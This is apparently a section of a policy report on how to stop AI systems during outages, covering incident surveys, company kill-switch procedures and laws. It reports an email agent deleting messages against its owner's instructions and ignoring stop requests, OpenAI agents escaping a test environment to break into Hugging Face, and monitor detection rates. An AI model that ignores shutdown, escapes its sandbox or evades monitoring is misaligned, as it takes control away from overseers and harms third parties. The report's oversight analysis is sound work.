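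The United States has no federal safety law for driverless cars, and in May 2026 the bill that would create one was still a draft. California's DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speed and area of operation. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Before the next blackout, the DMV could test a few dozen cars on a closed road by cutting the link to their human helpers, record where the cars stop and how long they take to get out of the way, and use the results to limit the size of the fleet.

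## Software agents and hosted models: incident surveys, company procedures and laws

Software agents are harder than robotaxis to test with their connections cut, because parts of a single agent often run on several companies' computers. Evidence on how people stop agents comes mostly from incident reports and from the companies themselves. The power and network were working in the best-known cases of 2026, so those cases provide little evidence about how to stop an agent during an outage. Hardly any AI laws deal with outages.

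### How often anybody stops a harmful AI

Perez surveyed the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms involving AI. He used 80 of its 1,480 entries to develop a coding scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez dropped 187 cases in which the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

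In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. (Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop.) The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
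| A technical cut-off in the system itself | 32 |

Successful stops are underreported here, as in the list of drone crashes, so their true share is probably higher. Most entries also concern harms such as deepfakes and defamation, which have little in common with a runaway pump.

Only 120 incidents involved agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Perez includes robotaxis and patrol robots in this group. Something stopped the system in 38 of these cases. Perez's counts imply that, in the other 82, a stop was available but unused in 47 cases and possible but absent in 35. Of those 35, 30 lacked the technology for a stop and five lacked the legal authority. Across all types of AI, legal gaps outnumbered technical ones by 506 to 126, but that result depends heavily on a rule that classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

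The 30 technical gaps involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. Only the six software agent cases are therefore evidence about an agent like the one at the pumping station.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of the retained cases, and on whether a stop was possible in 60 percent. Some of that agreement is chance, because "nothing stopped it" is the usual answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. They can also agree on a wrong answer. When Perez reread 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. He settled their disagreements about agentic systems himself, but there is no agreement figure for the split between missing technology and missing authority. The 30 out of 35 is a reasonable indication of where the problem lies, though not a precise one.

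The coding also doesn't record whether an outage disabled a stop. If a storm cut the operator's link to the pumps, a coder could reasonably class the stop as available but unused, or as absent for technical reasons, and neither classification would record the storm. To fix this, the database could record whether each system had a stop and whether it was in working order. Perez found only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Broken overrides could easily be more common than resisted ones, but this survey can't show whether they are.

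### The email agent that ignored its owner

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had an agent called OpenClaw sorting her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and she had to run to the computer it was using. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot of her telling the agent that it stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

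These accounts, like the one by Krebs on Security (2026), rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. Her story is credible because it embarrassed her professionally and the screenshots show her messages in the same chat as the agent's commands. The posts and screenshots don't establish why her messages had no effect. The agent may have read them and carried on, or it may not have read them until it finished a batch of work.

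Yue's phone could only send a request to the agent, which then had to act on it. Killing the processes did not depend on the agent. An operator whose "stop" button sends a chat message also relies on the agent to act on it, even with a perfect link.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it did well. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which relays a TechCrunch report, she believes the larger size of her real inbox triggered compaction. Compaction condenses the older parts of a long session to make room, and instructions can get lost. A rule that exists only in the conversation is therefore unreliable. The mail program could enforce the rule instead, by refusing to delete more than a few messages without the owner's approval.

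Perez suggests delaying an instruction's irreversible effects, for example by keeping deleted files recoverable. This would help even if every means of stopping the agent had failed, because the owner could undo the damage once she regained access.

An operator can also stop an agent by taking away its logins. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft, the vendor, claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The approach is sound because it relies on other systems to refuse the agent access.

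### Withdrawing a hosted model

Many agents rely on hosted models, which run on the supplier's servers and which customers reach over the internet. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two such models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

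This was an easy test of an off switch, because Anthropic's staff, network and servers were all working and the company complied even though it disputed the order. The shutdown was still much broader than the government had asked for. Mythos 5 was available only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, and the Americans among them also lost access. Anthropic then trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the withdrawal.

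A water company whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have needed another way to control its pumps for those 19 days, because its reservoirs last only eight hours. The simple level-based controller could have run the pumps. A company without one would have had to send out crews at once.

Restarting a paused system can also cause trouble. In an undated incident report, OpenAI describes how a protective circuit breaker paused part of the system that assigns computers to its models. Other software kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the changes all ran at once and took many servers out of service, disrupting several models for about 30 minutes. An agent at a pumping station could cause a similar failure if it restarted with pump commands queued six hours earlier. The controller should discard such commands and make the agent read the reservoir level again before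 it acts.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defenses, without knowing where it came from. By Perez's account, OpenAI took another four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, so it failed at the first step of overriding them, which is noticing the problem.

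OpenAI has since changed its procedure. According to Scribner, a monitoring AI reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Responders must then pause the activity unless they identify the alert as false within 30 minutes.

This rule is a good default because staff who are unsure have to stop the agents. But a person still has to pause them, so the agents carry on if the alert never arrives or the responder is asleep. OpenAI could make the activity pause automatically after 30 minutes unless somebody clears it. The company says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

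The 30-minute limit also starts only when the monitor raises an alarm, so it doesn't help with attacks the monitor misses. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgment afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Anthropic has published a harder test of its own monitoring, in which it ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitor never caught 20 of the attacks, caught eight every time and caught the other 12 only some of the time, so it caught between 23 and 47 percent of all attempts. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figure may be higher in everyday use.

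People can also be slow to respond. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. Even the 30-minute limit would be too slow for the pumping station, where the reservoir overflows in 20 minutes.

These stops would fare differently if the person in charge lost her network connection:

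| Stop | What it needs | If the operator's connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| A chat message to the email agent | The agent's cooperation | The agent carries on |
| Killing the agent's processes on site | Somebody at the keyboard | It still works |
| Blocking an agent's credentials | Services that check with a central system | The agent keeps its access |
| Withdrawing a hosted model | Staff access to the supplier's servers | The model keeps running for everyone who can still reach it |
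| OpenAI's pause | An alarm, an awake responder and a working pause command | The agents carry on |

Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or halting the development or release of a dangerous model, but contain no commitments about stopping one already in use. Microsoft's 2022 standard is more practical because it requires developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long this would take to reach every endpoint. That delay matters, since Google's red button took 40 minutes to work everywhere. But Microsoft requires only the description, so a developer could comply by writing that there is no way to turn features off.

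### What the law asks of a switch

The EU AI Act's stop requirement, Article 14(4)(e), applies to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The supplier has to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that staff at the organization using the system can operate, but no public authority can operate it. The Act requires suppliers to test high-risk systems before sale, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to rehearse the stop afterwards. Article 15(4) says that backup plans may be part of making a system robust, so they are optional. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 regulation revised the schedule for several high-risk duties, so a company would need to check whether Article 14 binds it yet.

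The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off individual accounts or all users, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Hall reported in mid-September that the bill was still in committee.

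The bill's list of serious incidents includes interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people, and an AI hiding its actions from a monitor. A shutdown switch that fails because of a broken cable probably wouldn't qualify, so the company might not have to report it. The government would check that a company had carried out an order, but the bill doesn't require tests before an order is needed. The Secretary would only have to consider whether to require a move to backup systems, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

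As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to ensure that they could disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to review and test a plan every year for running the facility without the AI. An amendment removed the shutdown duty, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The version in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy, which the operator writes after it has started using the AI. In writing the policy, the operator must consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. That framework calls for ways to deactivate an AI, but the operator can reject this advice after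 considering it.

The amendment may also make a later shutdown rule harder to defend. Under the Act, the state can restrict computing only for a compelling public interest. The introduced bill listed making sure that AI-run infrastructure can be shut down as one such interest. The enacted text, in Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions*, instead lists making sure that the facility develops a policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so Montana could still pass a shutdown rule, but its lawyers would have to argue for an interest that the legislature removed from the bill.

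| Rule | Testing the stop | Backup power | Independent access | Service without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Before sale only | No | No | Optional |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Only a check after an order | No | No | Officials must consider it |
| Montana, as introduced | Yearly test of the fallback plan | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Montana, as enacted | No | No | No | No |

Perez's wider survey covers 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, but leaves out laws on particular activities, such as California's robotaxi rules. Only seven of the 40 contain a binding requirement to stop an AI or be able to stop one: the EU Act, a California law on labeling AI content, and five laws from China, South Korea and Vietnam. Of these, only the EU Act, one of South Korea's two laws and Vietnam's law cover stopping a running AI system. The other four provide for suspending a service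 or ending someone's right to use it. The stop provisions in the six laws other than the EU Act require none of the four things in the table. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to protect lives, but officials can only recommend that companies build in a way to do it.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control them. No law in force covers the program's server, the chips or the power supply, and none sets the order in which to stop the rest. If the model's supplier shuts it off while the agent is running pumps, the agent's last instruction to the pumps stays in effect.

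### Should the law require a switch?

The strongest reason for a legal duty is that companies have little incentive to stop their own products. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that this is true even when a switch is easy to build, because a shutdown hurts a company's competitive position and disrupts its operations. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) notes that no current rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervention. For hosted models, the duty should also be easy to meet, since the June withdrawal showed that a supplier can already do most of what it would require.

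Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to build shutdown switches even without a law. That incentive is weaker when the people at risk aren't the customers, as with the town below the reservoir, so a legal duty is most useful in those cases.

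Some critics object to the idea of a single switch. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute calls it reductive because so many connected technologies are involved. Perez's six places support that objection, but the objection is a reason to write a more detailed law. Abuse is a harder problem. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding for the June order, and under the bill a shutdown would stay in force while a company petitioned for reconsideration. An impostor could also send a false stop command.

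The most serious objection is that if hospitals, banks and waterworks all rent the same model, stopping it because of misbehavior at one customer could harm people at all the others. The bill would allow a stop limited to particular accounts or patterns of use. But the supplier would need to know beforehand which accounts belong to hospitals, and Anthropic could not even sort its users by nationality.

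Suppose a misbehaving model would do $10 billion of damage, and stopping it would cost the services that depend on it $1 billion (all figures here are invented). Officials who want to minimize expected harm should then stop it only when they are more than 10 percent sure of the danger. If those services could run without the model, so that stopping it cost only $50 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5 percent. A fallback thus protects the public from the effects of a shutdown and makes it reasonable to shut a model down on weaker evidence.

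Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum level of service during an AI outage, such as enough to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing. According to Perez, existing US emergency planning rules for health data, the power grid and banks don't require the ability to operate without AI. The duty would cost money because staff would have to keep up skills they seldom use, and some of the savings that made the AI attractive would disappear.

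Perez would also require equipment under an agent's control to have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use without a login. At the pumping station, this stop would work even with the network down and the agent out of control, but only if somebody was there to use it. The Montana bill as introduced would have required both a way to disable the AI and a tested plan for running without it. It would be a good starting text for other legislatures, but they would need to add backup power for the stop and a way to reach it that doesn't depend on the AI or its network.
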